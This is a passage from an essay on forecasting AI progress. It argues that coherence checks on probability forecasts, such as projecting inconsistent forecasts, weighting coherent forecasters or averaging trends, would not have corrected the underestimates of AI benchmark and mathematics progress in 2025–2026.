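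Even a forecaster with contradictory forecasts would have gained very little accuracy from making them consistent. Suppose they had given a 5% chance that at least one Millennium Prize problem would be solved and a 7% chance that Navier–Stokes would be. The second event implies the first, so projection moves both forecasts to 6%. After OpenAI's proof, this change would have reduced the total squared error from 1.7674 to 1.7672.

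Comparing forecasts from different groups would not necessarily have helped either. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to Todd, AI had already reached 3 hours in April, and Todd's own forecast of 6 hours seems on track. If that forecast is right, three groups with very different backgrounds agreed closely on a number that was much too low.

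Giving more weight to coherent forecasters could have made the combined forecast worse. In the experiment about the Assad regime, superforecasters paid much more attention to the deadline than ordinary forecasters did. If superforecasters were also more consistent than AI experts on questions about AI, the weighting would have favored them, although they underestimated progress more than the experts did. That pattern may be changing, since the median superforecaster in the spring 2026 survey expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

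Todd's explanation for the early errors shows how the forecasts could be consistent but wrong. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Averaging two coherent sets of probabilities always gives another coherent set. For example, suppose the slow trend implies a 30% chance of a benchmark score of at least 60% and a 10% chance of at least 80%, while the fast trend implies 95% and 90%. The averages are 62.5% and 50%, which are coherent because the higher score is still less likely, but both are much too low if the fast trend continues.

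Todd also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as similar to a rise from 10% to 12%, but scores had been doubling steadily, so the next step after 10% would be 20%. Someone who makes this mistake will give every high score too low a probability, but will still rate each higher score as less likely than the one below it. Benchmark scores and open problems are even less closely linked. Todd had thought that AI might solve hard problems with known answers long before it had new mathematical ideas. A forecaster could therefore have expected a score of 94% on FrontierMath and given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem without breaking any rule of probability.
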